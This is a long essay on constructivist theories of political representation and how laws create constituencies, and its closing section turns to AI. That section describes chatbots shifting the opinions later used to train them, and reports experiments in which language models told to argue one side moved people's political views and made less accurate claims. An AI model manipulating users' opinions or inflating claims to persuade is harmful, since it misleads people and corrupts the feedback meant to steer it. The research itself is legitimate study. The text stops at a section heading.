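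In interviews Disch does judge individuals. Disch told Democracy Paradox that American and British leaders manipulated the public before the Iraq war by staging a search for weapons as if the result would matter, after they had already decided to fight. Disch considers this worse than an ordinary lie. Reflexivity could explain why, although Disch does not make the connection. The search led people who doubted the case for war to think their doubts were being investigated, when no finding would have changed the decision. A representative could therefore have a duty not to pretend to take up objections.

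Another of Disch's judgments is harder to derive from the standard. Disch told Gentile Fusillo that, for a city councillor, paying for climate action often meant working "patiently but aggressively" against constituents' interests. The reason was an obligation to future residents, who cannot yet object. Disch also describes belief in a broadly inclusive democracy as "a value commitment" rather than a theory. That is fair, but it means constructivism alone gives no reason to value everybody's objections.

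A system can also allow objections without anything changing as a result. Norland's committee could reply courteously to every petitioner and never alter a decision. Disch's principle of interlocking institutions helps, since a second body may be able to force a review, but Disch does not say how often objections must succeed before anyone should believe that they are taken seriously.

Flint, Michigan, changed its water source in April 2014, and residents soon complained about the water. In March 2015 the city council voted 7–1 to return to the old supply, but a state-appointed manager refused, and Flint did not switch back until October. Disch admires how churches, neighbourhood associations and residents who tested the water themselves drew national attention to the crisis, but doubts that anyone in Flint thinks this mobilization made the poisoning worthwhile. The manager's power to overrule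 the council would fail the reflexivity standard. But the standard sets no deadline for a response, and Flint's residents needed a quick one.

Disch brought up Flint when the podcast's host asked how people could correct leaders who do not want democracy to work. She called the question "kind of a stumper" because such leaders can make it harder to vote, and voting is the easiest way for most people to object.

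## How laws create constituencies, 2012–2021

A law, unlike a letter or a town hall, can treat some people differently from others for decades, which gives them time to form a political identity. By 2012 Disch was citing research in which groups defined their interests in response to proposals that representatives made "from the top down". A 2013 workshop paper by Disch calls such results "constituent effects", and *Making Constituencies* (2021) calls them constituency effects, meaning the ways acts of representation create and divide political groups. The book counts laws, election promises, slogans and red baseball caps among these acts.

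Disch's main evidence comes from research on policy feedback, the influence of existing laws on later politics. That research was not about theories of representation, so the constructivist interpretation is Disch's own.

### Categories and groups

The sociologist Brubaker distinguishes categories from groups in *Ethnicity without groups*, a 2002 article whose ideas Disch adopts. A category is a label for people who may have nothing to do with one another, such as everyone born in 1950. Members of a group recognize one another, feel some solidarity and can act together. A category is "at best a potential basis" for a group. Brubaker calls the habit of confusing the two "groupism". Journalists do this when they report that "the Kurds" want something that one Kurdish organization has demanded.

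Brubaker also thinks a group's solidarity can rise and fall. In early 1998 the small and badly equipped Kosovo Liberation Army attacked Serbian police to provoke reprisals, which fell mostly on civilians. The violence strengthened solidarity among Kosovo's Albanians and among its Serbs, and brought the rebels money and recruits. But earlier conflicts had already created strong loyalties for the rebels to use. Other attempts to build solidarity fail. In the Romanian city of Cluj, politicians fought over nationality throughout the 1990s, yet Brubaker found that ordinary residents seldom felt or acted as members of opposing national groups.

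A constituency effect therefore requires both a law that names a category and people in that category who come to recognize one another and act together. Disch takes one example, Belgium, from the political scientist David Cameron. Dutch and French speakers had lived in separate regions for centuries, but the main political conflict was between Catholics and secular liberals. A settlement over school funding eased that conflict in 1958, and laws of the 1960s then fixed a border between officially single-language regions. Language-based parties grew afterwards, as if they expressed an ancient division. The laws clearly strengthened the division, but they did not begin it, since the Flemish nationalist party Volksunie dates from 1954 and Flemish campaigners had demanded the border.

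### How Social Security organized older Americans

The best-documented case is Social Security, the American public pension. Campbell (2003), in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of *How Policies Make Citizens*, explains how it changed the political position of older people. The process had four steps:

1. In 1935 Congress created a category by promising pensions to retired workers from the age of 65. Benefits were still modest in the 1950s and reached only some older people, who took less part in politics than younger people did.
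2. Congress then made the pensions more generous, with large increases in 1950 and 1972. Older people gained income and could afford to retire, which left them more time for politics.
3. Their living standards now depended on decisions in Washington, so they had a reason to follow politics. They also shared an identity as recipients, to which parties and organizations such as AARP, founded in 1958, could appeal.
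4. Threats to the programme set them in motion. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early. Older people protested, and within days the Senate voted 96–0 against such cuts. The benefits that survived continued to give recipients the means to defend them.

By 2002, older Americans had come to vote and give money to campaigns at higher rates than any other age group. This trend doesn't prove that Social Security was the cause, because later generations of older people also had more schooling and better health. A comparison between richer and poorer recipients is more persuasive. Richer Americans usually take more part in politics, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that activity over Social Security, especially letter writing, falls as income rises. Poorer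 recipients have more to lose because they depend on the programme for more of their income. If schooling or health explained the activity, richer recipients should have written more of the letters.

In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Campbell adds that this activity makes political participation much more equal among older Americans than in other age groups. The evidence for a shared identity is weaker, since people can write to Congress to protect their own income without feeling that they belong to a group.

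Older Americans had also organized before they had a law to defend. In the mid-1930s the Townsend movement, which demanded $200 a month for people over 60, had about two million members and added to the pressure for public pensions. Social Security thus gave lasting resources to a constituency that already partly existed. This supports a moderate constructivism better than the claim that representation alone creates groups.

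People whom a law has helped to organize can evidently reject both a later law and their best-known representative. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare to cover catastrophic illness and charged better-off recipients an extra tax to help pay for it. AARP supported the law, but so many older people objected that Congress repealed most of it the next year.

### What clients learned from welfare offices

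Laws can also discourage people in a category from becoming a group. *Lessons of Welfare* (Soss 1999) compared two American programmes whose clients came from overlapping populations. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) supported poor families, mostly headed by single mothers. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) pays workers who have had to stop working because of a disability.

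Soss interviewed about 50 clients in depth. AFDC recipients had to keep proving that they qualified, and caseworkers could summon them at any time and ask about their private lives. Many concluded that complaining was useless or might cost them their benefits. SSDI recipients had fewer such encounters, usually contacted the agency when they wanted something, and more often found that it responded. Soss found that people in both programmes took the agency as an example of how government works, so the AFDC recipients' experience made them less willing to take part in politics. Campbell notes that welfare recipients participate even less than their incomes and education would predict.

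The two sets of clients were not identical before they applied. SSDI requires a record of paid work, and people with years of steady employment may already have been more confident with officials. Within AFDC, however, Soss found that recipients whose children attended Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it is run, tended to be more hopeful about taking part than other recipients. Parents who chose Head Start may have been more confident to begin with, but this result makes it harder to attribute the differences entirely to poverty.

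A lottery provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. In 2008 Oregon drew names to decide which adults could apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein later found that coverage raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7%, but found no effect on turnout in later elections. So a benefit can bring people into politics, though perhaps only briefly. The study did not examine whether the lottery winners began to think of themselves as a group.

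AFDC recipients still formed the National Welfare Rights Organization in the 1960s, and they won better treatment from many welfare offices before it collapsed in 1975. A law that discourages a constituency may make organizing harder without preventing it.

### Public money in private pensions

Social Security pays recipients directly, but the United States also subsidizes private pensions through tax exemptions that few people notice. Jacob Hacker tells their history in *The Divided Welfare State* (2002). Congress began to exempt employers' pension funds from tax in the 1920s, and the exemptions grew into a subsidy worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

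Suppose an employer pays $1,000 into a worker's pension fund instead of adding it to the worker's wages. The worker owes no tax on the money or its investment growth until retirement. A manager taxed at 35% postpones $350 in tax, while a cleaner taxed at 15% postpones $150. A cleaner whose employer offers no pension doesn't get this tax break. The government gives up revenue in the first two cases, but nobody receives a government cheque, and Congress doesn't have to vote on the cost each year.

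This arrangement gives employers, insurers and covered workers a reason to defend private pensions, and it leaves those workers with less need for a larger public pension. People without a workplace pension are unlikely to organize against a subsidy they have never heard of. Disch regards this as a way of suppressing opposition without persuading or silencing anyone.

A 2008 survey analysed by the political scientist Suzanne Mettler supports the claim that tax breaks are hard to see as government benefits. Of the people who had used the tax deduction for mortgage interest, 60% said they had never used a government social programme. But 44% of Social Security recipients said the same, even though they receive monthly payments, so the form of a benefit only partly explains whether people notice it.

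It is also hard to tell whether an interest group shaped a law or the law shaped the group. Hacker and Pierson, in *Business Power and Social Policy*, warn against inferring that employers influenced a welfare law merely because the result matched what they wanted. Employers may have come to like a law only after adapting to it. The same caution applies to claims that a law created a constituency, because a group that defends the law today may have existed before it did. Researchers therefore need evidence of what people wanted before the law passed.

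### The campaign against welfare, 1992–1998

In his 1992 campaign, Bill Clinton promised to "end welfare as we know it". Republicans made stricter welfare rules part of their Contract with America in 1994, and in August 1996 Clinton signed a law that abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children. The law instead gave states fixed grants, required most adult recipients to work or prepare for work, and limited federally funded support to five years per family.

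In *Disciplining the Poor* (2011), Soss, Fording and Schram compared this campaign with public opinion. The share of Americans who named welfare as an important national problem rose from 7% in 1992 to 26.6% in 1996, then fell to about 8% by 1998. Negative stereotypes of Black people rose and fell at about the same time. For Disch, the politicians drew attention to a policy and also distinguished taxpayers who worked from people who supposedly would not. Many white Americans understood that distinction in racial terms.

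The timing of people's concern about welfare fits the campaign much better than it fits the number of recipients. AFDC enrollment peaked at about 14 million in 1994 and was already falling by 1996, when concern was highest, so it is unlikely that people were simply reacting to a growing welfare system.

The later fall in concern is harder to interpret. People may have stopped worrying because politicians stopped talking about welfare, or because the new law seemed to have dealt with the problem. The second would be an ordinary response to policy, of the kind Soroka and Wlezien describe. Three surveys also cannot show whether the campaign caused the stereotyping, since politicians may have chosen the issue to exploit existing prejudice.

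Later evidence suggests that racial prejudice about welfare outlasted public concern about it. Spence, in *The end of welfare as we know it*, quotes a study by Joshua Dyck and Laura Hussey of national surveys from 1992 to 2004. They found that white Americans who thought Black people were lazy were still more likely to oppose welfare spending years after the reform, even though fewer people talked about welfare by then. The 1990s campaign probably made use of an older constituency effect, in which decades of politics and news coverage had already linked welfare with race.

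Concern about poverty had risen more slowly in the 1960s, during years of civil rights protests, journalism and community organizing, which suggests that people had more time to hear from the poor themselves and to argue about what to do. But the speed of a change in opinion is weak evidence of who started it. Lyndon Johnson declared a "war on poverty" in 1964 before most voters had asked for one, so this slower rise in concern was also partly due to a campaign from above.

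### Three signs of undemocratic effects

Disch's cases suggest three warning signs that a constituency effect is undemocratic: a law hides people's stake in a public decision, so they don't oppose it; public concern rises and falls with a campaign by politicians; or an appeal wins support by lowering another group's standing as equals. Constructivism explains how each of these can happen, but it is less certain whether it also explains what is wrong with them.

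The objection to hidden stakes follows most closely from reflexivity, because people cannot object to a subsidy they don't know exists. But saying that the cleaner has a hidden stake in pension policy seems to give the cleaner an interest that nobody has yet represented, and a strict constructivist would deny that such interests exist. Disch can avoid this problem by treating the stake as a fact about money: the subsidy costs the cleaner something whether or not anyone talks about it, and the cleaner can decide how much that matters after learning of it. Both this fact and the principle that people should be able to contest decisions that affect them come from outside the theory. The principle is democratic rather than distinctively liberal, and someone could reject it while accepting every constructivist claim about how groups form.

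Concern that follows a campaign is a poor warning sign by itself. On Disch's account, Americans came to care about lead in petrol because other people got them to care. Treating concern as suspect whenever leaders have aroused it would bring back the idea that citizens' real preferences must come first, which Disch rejects. The sign is more useful when combined with evidence about who could reply. The welfare recipients targeted by the change had few resources and little access to the news, and many had learned from dealing with government that protest was pointless. Their difficulty in objecting matters more than the size and timing of the change.

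The rule against lowering a group's equal standing is the one most clearly borrowed from liberals, who have long argued that the state owes every citizen equal respect. Disch could try to derive it from reflexivity, because people whom politicians describe as lazy or dangerous often find it harder to get a hearing, and Soss shows how demeaning treatment can discourage people from speaking up. But insults can also mobilize people. In 1994 California's voters passed Proposition 187, which would have denied most public services to undocumented immigrants, after a campaign that many Latinos found insulting. Many Latino immigrants then became citizens, and those newly naturalized in California voted at unusually high rates in 1996. If appeals were judged only by how many objections they provoked, this campaign would count as good for democracy, so Disch needs equal standing as a separate principle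 to condemn it.

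## Whether constructivists can tell good representation from bad, 2012–2026

Disch needed a principle of equal standing to condemn the campaign for Proposition 187, and the theory of constituency effects does not provide one. Critics think all constructivists have this problem, which they call a normative deficit. In their view, constructivists can explain how representatives form groups but cannot say when they do it well or badly. The philosopher Simon Critchley asked in 2004 whether Laclau's theory had such a deficit, and other critics later asked the same about Saward and Disch.

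The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Representatives misrepresent a group only if they depart from something true of it, such as its interests or wishes.
2. A group has no interests or wishes until someone represents it.
3. So a representative has nothing to depart from, and cannot misrepresent the group.
4. Misrepresenting the group is the only fault that a representative can commit as a representative.
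5. So nobody can fault a representative.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, because it would excuse a union leader who traded the members' pensions for a seat on the company's board. Constructivists therefore have to reject the second step or the fourth. They can say that something about a group exists before it is represented, or that representatives can do wrong in other ways, for example by silencing the people they speak for.

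### How much exists beforehand

Strong constructivists accept the second step as it stands. Moderate constructivists think that representatives rework what already exists, including people's incomes, customs and grievances, and descriptions by earlier representatives. Bíba (2024) takes the moderate view in *Powers of Will and Opinion* and cites both Saward and Disch in support.

Rubinelli finds both views in *Making Constituencies*. Some passages take the strong view that nothing outside representation explains how a constituency forms, while in others representatives activate an identity that voters already had. Rubinelli argues that the strong view has trouble even as an explanation, because if representatives create every political preference, it is hard to see why the same appeal moves some people and not others. A strong constructivist could answer that representatives aim only at the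 people they end up mobilizing, but then every attempt would succeed by definition. The politicians of Cluj fought over nationality for a decade without dividing most residents, which shows that attempts can fail.

The strong view also leaves Disch no grounds for calling some kinds of mobilization harmful, though the book does so. Rubinelli suggests two solutions. Theorists could stop ranking kinds of representation and simply try to ensure their own side wins. Or they could judge the process that forms groups, for example by whether it is inclusive and deliberative. The first option is consistent, but it gives undecided people no reason to join either side. Most constructivists have chosen something like the second.

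Moderate constructivists can more easily tell good representation from bad, because they can appeal to facts that existed before anyone described the group. The union's members already had pensions, so moderate constructivists can say what their leader gave away. But politicians mostly argue over descriptions that fit such facts about equally well, so the facts can't settle which description is better. For example, a farmer's circumstances may rule out calling her a factory worker but fit both "ecological farmer" and "small business owner".

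How much of a division exists before politicians represent it also matters for explaining why Americans have sorted themselves into two hostile camps. The philosopher Robert Talisse reviewed *Making Constituencies* in 2022, and Disch answered in *Response to Robert B. Talisse’s Review of Making Constituencies* (2022). In his own books, Talisse argues that people who deal mainly with the like-minded grow more extreme and come to think their opponents unfit for democracy. In the interview published in 2025, Disch prefers to blame politicians, who win supporters by presenting every election as a fight in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Disch doesn't deny that the division is visible, but treats it as a product of representation rather than something politicians must represent. If Talisse is right, leaders exploit a tendency they did not create, and ordinary citizens share responsibility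 for resisting it. His *Sustaining Democracy* (2021) argues that citizens owe it to their opponents to treat them as equals.

### Feeling represented and having power

The political scientist Eline Severs pressed this objection against Saward in 2010. As Bíba summarizes it, Saward confuses "feeling represented" with "being represented". For example, carers might feel well represented by a campaigner who has never won them anything. In 2012 Severs proposed a way to identify substantive claims, which concern what a group needs. Separating these claims from others is useful because a researcher who counted every mention of women in a parliament's speeches would learn little about whether anyone had acted for them.

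Many constructivists responded to such criticism by examining whether citizens are in a good position to judge their representatives. In 2018 Severs and the political theorist Suzanne Dovi argued that this approach overlooks representatives' role as gatekeepers, who help decide which people get a hearing at all. They argued that it also overlooks how greatly people differ in their freedom to question their circumstances and in how seriously others take them when they speak.

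Severs and Dovi give the example of the Twitter hashtag #SolidarityIsForWhiteWomen, which Black feminists used to criticize white women's control of the feminist agenda. People could join in without asking permission, but Twitter gave more prominence to those with many followers, and white feminists ended up dominating the discussion by announcing that they were listening. An observer who checked only whether everyone could speak would have missed this dominance.

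Severs and Dovi therefore want an ethics for individual representatives as well as a standard for systems. In *The Good Representative* (2007), Dovi argued that good democratic representatives are fair-minded, build critical trust and act as good gatekeepers. This view rejects the fourth step of the argument, because a representative can fail in all three ways without misstating anyone's interests. It also answers the complaint that any standard must assume a fixed list of what a group wants, because Severs and Dovi are asking how representatives use their power over people. But someone still has to specify what fair-mindedness requires, which constructivism does not do.

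Bíba sets out three objections that the Italian political theorist Nadia Urbinati raised in a 2019 chapter. Urbinati thinks democratic citizens have two powers. "Will" is the power to make decisions, which starts with the vote, and "opinion" is the power to discuss and criticize those decisions.

- Claims outside elections belong to opinion. The people who make them use civil liberties such as free speech, and the people who accept them gain no share in making law.
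- Such claims have nothing like the ballot to make people equal. Every vote counts the same, but a claim does better if its maker is rich, famous or eloquent.
- Saward treats democracy as something that people do spontaneously and institutions as limits placed on it from outside. For Urbinati, democracy partly consists in its procedures, because they give citizens an equal freedom to take part.

Hayat reads Urbinati as offering constructivists a choice. Either representative claims are mere advocacy, or their makers want democratic legitimacy and must submit to elections.

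The objection about equality is serious in Bono's case, because his fame got him meetings that no farmer in Malawi could have had. Saward answers that people also enjoy "fleeting and fragmentary" equalities outside elections, and that these matter to democracy. A modest example would be a public meeting that gives every speaker three minutes. Bíba, who otherwise sides with Urbinati, concedes that the equality of the ballot is brief too, since other inequalities are irrelevant only while officials count the votes.

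Hayat replies that an election is only a sophisticated way of making representative claims. An electoral victory shows that voters agree with the winner, but the winner may have persuaded them dishonestly. This objection holds against equal votes alone, which would not reveal whether the representative who moved a district from 40% to 55% had told voters the truth. But Urbinati's procedures also include free public criticism and a way for people to remove a representative who misled them.

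### A standpoint that people have to build

Disch answered the charge in a 2015 article whose title asks whether the constructivist turn is a "normative dead-end". Saward had argued that citizens rather than theorists should judge representative claims, and called this the citizen standpoint. Disch gives the phrase a more demanding meaning. She treats a standpoint as "an epistemological and political achievement" that develops out of political movements, critical theories and research, and not simply as whatever people happen to think.

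For example, before American feminists named sexual harassment in the 1970s, many women treated a boss's advances as an unpleasant part of working life. A survey in 1960 might have found few objections to employers or unions that ignored the problem. Judging from the citizen standpoint means counting the people who accepted a claim and also examining the power relations and institutions under which they accepted it.

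Disch criticized Saward for later adding conditions that theorists had fixed in advance, which seemed to take the judgment away from citizens again. Bíba thinks that Disch separates theorists from citizens too sharply, because ordinary citizens can also judge by general principles. He is surely right, since a voter with no interest in political theory can still object to a governing party owning all the television stations.

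The main weakness of Disch's reply is that movements have leaders. Gentile Fusillo, whose article came out in print in 2025, points out that representatives help to construct the standpoint from which people are supposed to judge them. The feminists who named sexual harassment were themselves representatives, since they spoke for other women. Movements with opposite aims also produce their own theories and research, so Disch needs a reason to trust some of them more than others. Disch could ask whether a movement exposes domination or defends it, but the judgment would then rest on the principle that domination is wrong.

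### Claims that people can test

In Hayat's terms, representation can be a proposition rather than an imposition only if people can judge a claim that helped to make them a group. To explain where that ability comes from, Hayat draws on the French pragmatic sociologist Luc Boltanski, who distinguishes "reality", the accounts that institutions give of things, from "the world", everything that happens. No account covers everything, so people sometimes find that an account does not fit their experience and begin to doubt it. Similarly, any description of a group leaves out much of its members' lives, and they can use what is missing as evidence against the description.

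Hayat uses American feminism as an example. From the early 1970s some feminists asked whether white women could speak for Black women, or rich women for poor ones. The writer bell hooks argued that the movement had treated the white woman's experience as if it were every American woman's. These critics still saw women as a political group, but argued for a different description of it, using experiences that earlier leaders had considered irrelevant.

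Hayat judges representation by inclusiveness, a quality of the represented rather than the representative. People have it when they can act effectively in society and can intervene, often disruptively, in what others say on their behalf. Representation is better the more it increases direct participation and the testing of claims. Hayat therefore distrusts undisputed agreement between representatives and the people they speak for, because the weaker members of the group may have gone unheard.

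That suspicion is often reasonable, but it can mislead. If almost everyone in a village wants a well and their councillor gets one built, the lack of argument doesn't indicate domination. Hayat allows that people may test a claim and then accept it, but an observer would need evidence that they had tested it, and contented villagers have little reason to provide any. Hayat also admits that inclusiveness is only one feature of democratic representation, and that a fuller theory would need to include equality and the common good.

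### Acting for people and portraying them

Fossen thinks much of the dispute comes from using the word "represent" for two activities. A lawyer represents her client in court, and in her closing statement she also represents her client as an innocent bystander. The first relation has two terms, the lawyer and the client, while the second has three: the statement, the client, and the description "innocent bystander".

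Fossen thinks constructivists are mainly right about portraits. He imagines a self-conscious king who sees himself painted as majestic, gains confidence, and becomes majestic. The portrait changed the king, but he had to exist for it to portray him. So the people a representative describes can exist before the description and still change because of it.

The American Declaration of Independence is a harder case, because it was issued in the name of a people that did not yet exist. Fossen argues that its "we" referred to whoever would turn out to be a member. Colonists joined that people afterwards, by treating themselves and one another as the people the Declaration described. They could also refuse, by denying that they belonged or by rejecting the Declaration's description of them. Even a strong form of constructivism therefore requires actual people to respond.

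Fossen then defends Pitkin's claim that the representative must be responsive to the represented "rather than the other way around". Disch takes this to mean that influence may run only from the represented to the representative. Fossen takes it to mean that representatives must justify what they do by the interests of the represented, who owe them no such justification. The representative who won over 15% of a district may have done nothing wrong by persuading people, but cannot defend the bill just by saying that they want it now. The representative must explain how the bill serves the district, and must take it seriously when constituents describe their interests differently.

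Fossen's criterion removes the supposed conflict between constructivism and responsiveness, but it is less useful for choosing between representatives. It excludes politicians who refuse to listen, while a politician who listens can pass and still be mistaken. Fossen gives nobody the last word on what people's interests are, so two politicians could defend opposite policies, listen carefully to objections, and both pass.

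### Equality, systems and real choices

The political theorist Sofia Näsström starts from Montesquieu's view that each form of government depends on a principle that moves people to sustain it, such as honour in a monarchy or fear in a despotism. A government can keep all its institutions and still decay if this principle weakens. Näsström applied this to representation in 2015, arguing that popular control of government is democratic only when people exercise it "on equal terms".

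In her 2021 book, Näsström tries to free democracy from the idea of a sovereign people. One reason, she explains in *O duchu demokracie* (2024), an interview in a Czech journal, is that those who think democracy rests on such a people may come to believe that only an outside force or a "strong leader" can revive democracy. Näsström's criterion identifies what is wrong with many leaders who build a following, but a spirit is hard to observe, because politicians can praise equality while their ministries treat some citizens worse than others. The criterion also assumes equality rather than trying to derive it from constructivism.

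Jonathan Kuyper (2016) judges unelected representatives by their role in a wider democratic system, using standards from theories of deliberation. Kuyper's example is the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on copyright and counterfeit goods that the European Parliament rejected in 2012 after large protests. On this approach, a group protesting in the street can reasonably argue one side, while a group that advises the negotiators in private should be more open with the public. Not every campaigner has to be impartial. But somebody has to decide which standard applies to which role, and a speaker who spreads contempt might escape blame because other people replied well.

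In the 2025 interview Disch also suggests judging individual politicians by whether they let people choose among real options, rather than false ones that make people feel good but that nobody can carry out. A party that promises lower taxes and new hospitals without the means to pay for both would fail this test. Yet what counts as a real option depends on earlier political decisions. Single-payer insurance had no chance in Congress in 1993, so on a strict reading of the test politicians should not have offered it, even though Disch's wider theory favours giving such alternatives a hearing.

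Other work from 2025 does less to clarify the deficit. Wolkenstein and Wratil's definition of representation relies on citizens' positive evaluations. This makes representation easier to measure, but high scores would not answer Severs's question of whether people who feel represented really are.

### A leader who vilifies a minority

In a hypothetical country, one ethnic group makes up 80% of the population and another makes up 20%. Farmers, miners and pensioners in the larger group have never had much in common. A candidate tells them that they are "the honest nation" and that the minority lives off their work, although the minority pays more in taxes than it receives in benefits. The candidate wins a fair presidential election with 60% of the vote and still has 60% approval three years later. Members of the minority can vote, publish and protest, and nearly all of them oppose the president.

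| Criterion | Verdict | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (Saward) | Legitimate for much of the majority, but not for the whole nation | The minority rejects the claim |
| Citizen standpoint (Disch) | Probably condemns | The majority accepted the claim in a society where it has more power |
| Equal procedures (Urbinati) | Accepts the election, but condemns any attempt to govern as if the majority were the whole people | Citizens must be equally free to vote and criticize |
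| Inclusiveness (Hayat) | Unclear | Both groups are more active, but the president's supporters question little |
| Justification (Fossen) | Condemns, if the president ignores the minority's objections | A president acts for the minority too |
| Spirit of equality (Näsström) | Condemns | The president does not treat citizens as equals |
| Place in the system (Kuyper) | Depends on the replies | Other speakers may correct the president |
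| Individual ethics (Dovi) | Condemns | The president is neither fair-minded nor a good gatekeeper |

Fossen's verdict depends on the president's office. The leader of a farmers' movement could say the same things about the minority without claiming to act for it. As long as that leader listened to farmers, the minority could not complain that the leader had failed in the duty to justify decisions to the represented. Its members could still answer "that's not who we are", but Fossen denies that the people portrayed provide a ready-made standard of accuracy.

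The tax figures show that the president's main accusation is false, and no one needs a theory of representation to condemn a falsehood. But the president could do just as much harm by accurately reporting crimes by members of the minority and never mentioning similar crimes by anyone else.

Suppose the president then closes the minority's newspapers and takes away its right to vote. Every criterion in the table now counts against the government, because people who cannot speak or vote have lost much of their power to object. The criteria give different results mainly for the earlier period, when the president had insulted the minority but not silenced it. Only Näsström's and Dovi's criteria clearly rule out the insult, and both require representatives to respect citizens' equality. Talisse would add that the president's supporters also have a duty to respect it.

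### Who must be able to object

The argument for a normative deficit therefore fails as a general argument. Its fourth step is false, because the president wrongs the minority whether or not he misrepresents the majority. Moderate constructivists can also reject the second step by saying that some descriptions of a group contradict facts about its members.

But most of the replies have shifted the problem to the conditions under which people judge. They require that people be able to object, test claims or get an answer, which raises the question of which people must be able to do so. The president could say that the minority does not belong to the nation. Everyone in "the honest nation" could then vote, protest and question him, and he could claim to meet all the conditions. The problem also arises in practice, as when Myanmar's government denied the Rohingya citizenship.

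A strong constructivist has no good answer, because on that view representation also creates the boundaries of the people. A moderate one can point out that members of the minority pay the government's taxes and that its police can arrest them, whatever the president calls them. These facts give the minority a right to object if people should have a say in how their government rules them. Constructivists have to defend that principle on moral grounds.

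*Revisiting the constructivist turn in political representation* (2021) notes that theorists have tended to expand the possibilities of representation as broadly as they can. This makes it more obvious that constructivists need a principle for telling good representation from bad, but the standard view needs one too. Measuring congruence does not explain whose wishes to measure or why everyone's should count equally. A president who closed the minority's newspapers would score perfectly on congruence if most voters wanted them closed.

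## AI systems that shift the opinions they are trained to follow, 2022–2026

A representative can match a district's wishes by first changing them. AI developers may face the same problem even if no one campaigns, because they train chatbots on the judgments of people who also use chatbots. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked possible answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to give answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rankings help set the alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or instructions that developers train a system to follow.

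### How the loop works

If chatbots also influence opinion, the process forms a loop:

1. A developer collects people's judgments.
2. The developer trains a model on them.
3. People use the model.
4. Some of their views shift towards the model's.
5. The developer collects the shifted views and trains the next model on them.

Views that a model has shifted can reach the next model in several ways. Developers train on users' ratings of answers and may also train on their conversations. People publish essays and posts written with a chatbot's help, and these become training text. Developers may also ask the public how a model should behave, and the participants may have formed some of their opinions while using one. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not prevent this because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out, people themselves change before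 anyone records what they do as "human" data.

An invented example shows what the loop could do. Suppose 40% of the public puts privacy ahead of public safety, and the developer's own leaning on the same scale is 80. The leaning need not be deliberate, since it could enter through the choice of raters or the wording of their instructions. Let p be public support, s the developer's leaning and m the model's stance:

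m = 0.9p + 0.1s

In each round, public support moves a tenth of the way towards the model's stance, and the developer then trains a new model on the result:

new p = p + 0.1(m − p) = p + 0.01(s − p)

| Round | Public support | Model's stance | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 44.0 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 55.8 | 58.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 1.5 |

By round 29, a majority of the public puts privacy first. Scoring the model by its congruence with current opinion would show steady improvement, because that gap shrinks from 4 points to about 1.5. However, the model's gap from the public's original opinion grows from 4 points to almost 27.

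Most of this shift comes from repeating the survey. If the developer had kept training on the first survey, the model would have stayed at 44 and public support would have stopped there too. Updating the target here lets a small leaning grow in every round, even though it looks more democratic than keeping the target fixed.

A fixed target has its own dangers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that hold people back by drawing them towards their own past values. Circumstances change at a steady speed v, and people adapt to them at a rate w. The assistant updates its picture of its user at a rate λ and pulls the user towards that picture with strength α. In the long run:

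User's lag behind circumstances = v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

Gap between user and assistant = v ÷ λ

With λ at 0.1 and w at 0.05, raising α from 0 to 0.1 doubles the user's lag, from 20v to 40v. The gap between user and assistant stays at 10v, because α does not appear in the second formula. The direction of influence is different in the privacy example, but in both cases we cannot infer from a small gap between people and their AI how far the AI has influenced them.

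The privacy example leaves out everything else that forms opinions, such as friends, newspapers and personal experience. If these pull support back towards 40 by 1% of the distance in each round, support settles at 60 instead of approaching 80. If they pull it back by 9% of the distance, it settles at 44. The loop could therefore be a serious or a minor problem, depending on how strongly chatbots influence people and how long the influence lasts.

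### Paid conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether AI models shift political opinions, with 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model that researchers had told to argue one side, and rated it again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Letters from American legislators had moved voters by only 2 to 6 points, although in a very different setting.

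A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that the researchers followed up. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

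On the same day, *Nature* published a study of elections by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and paired each with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The Star's news report *Studies* (2025) says that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Harris. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, and about one participant in ten switched their stated vote. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so a real campaign might produce different results.

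In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that newer chatbots moved people's opinions by about 14 points, elite competitive debaters by 8 and professional canvassers by 7. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap. It closed only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had lied.

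When the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who collected new judgments once a year would pick up little of a single conversation's effect. Daily conversations with chatbots might renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments did not test that.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

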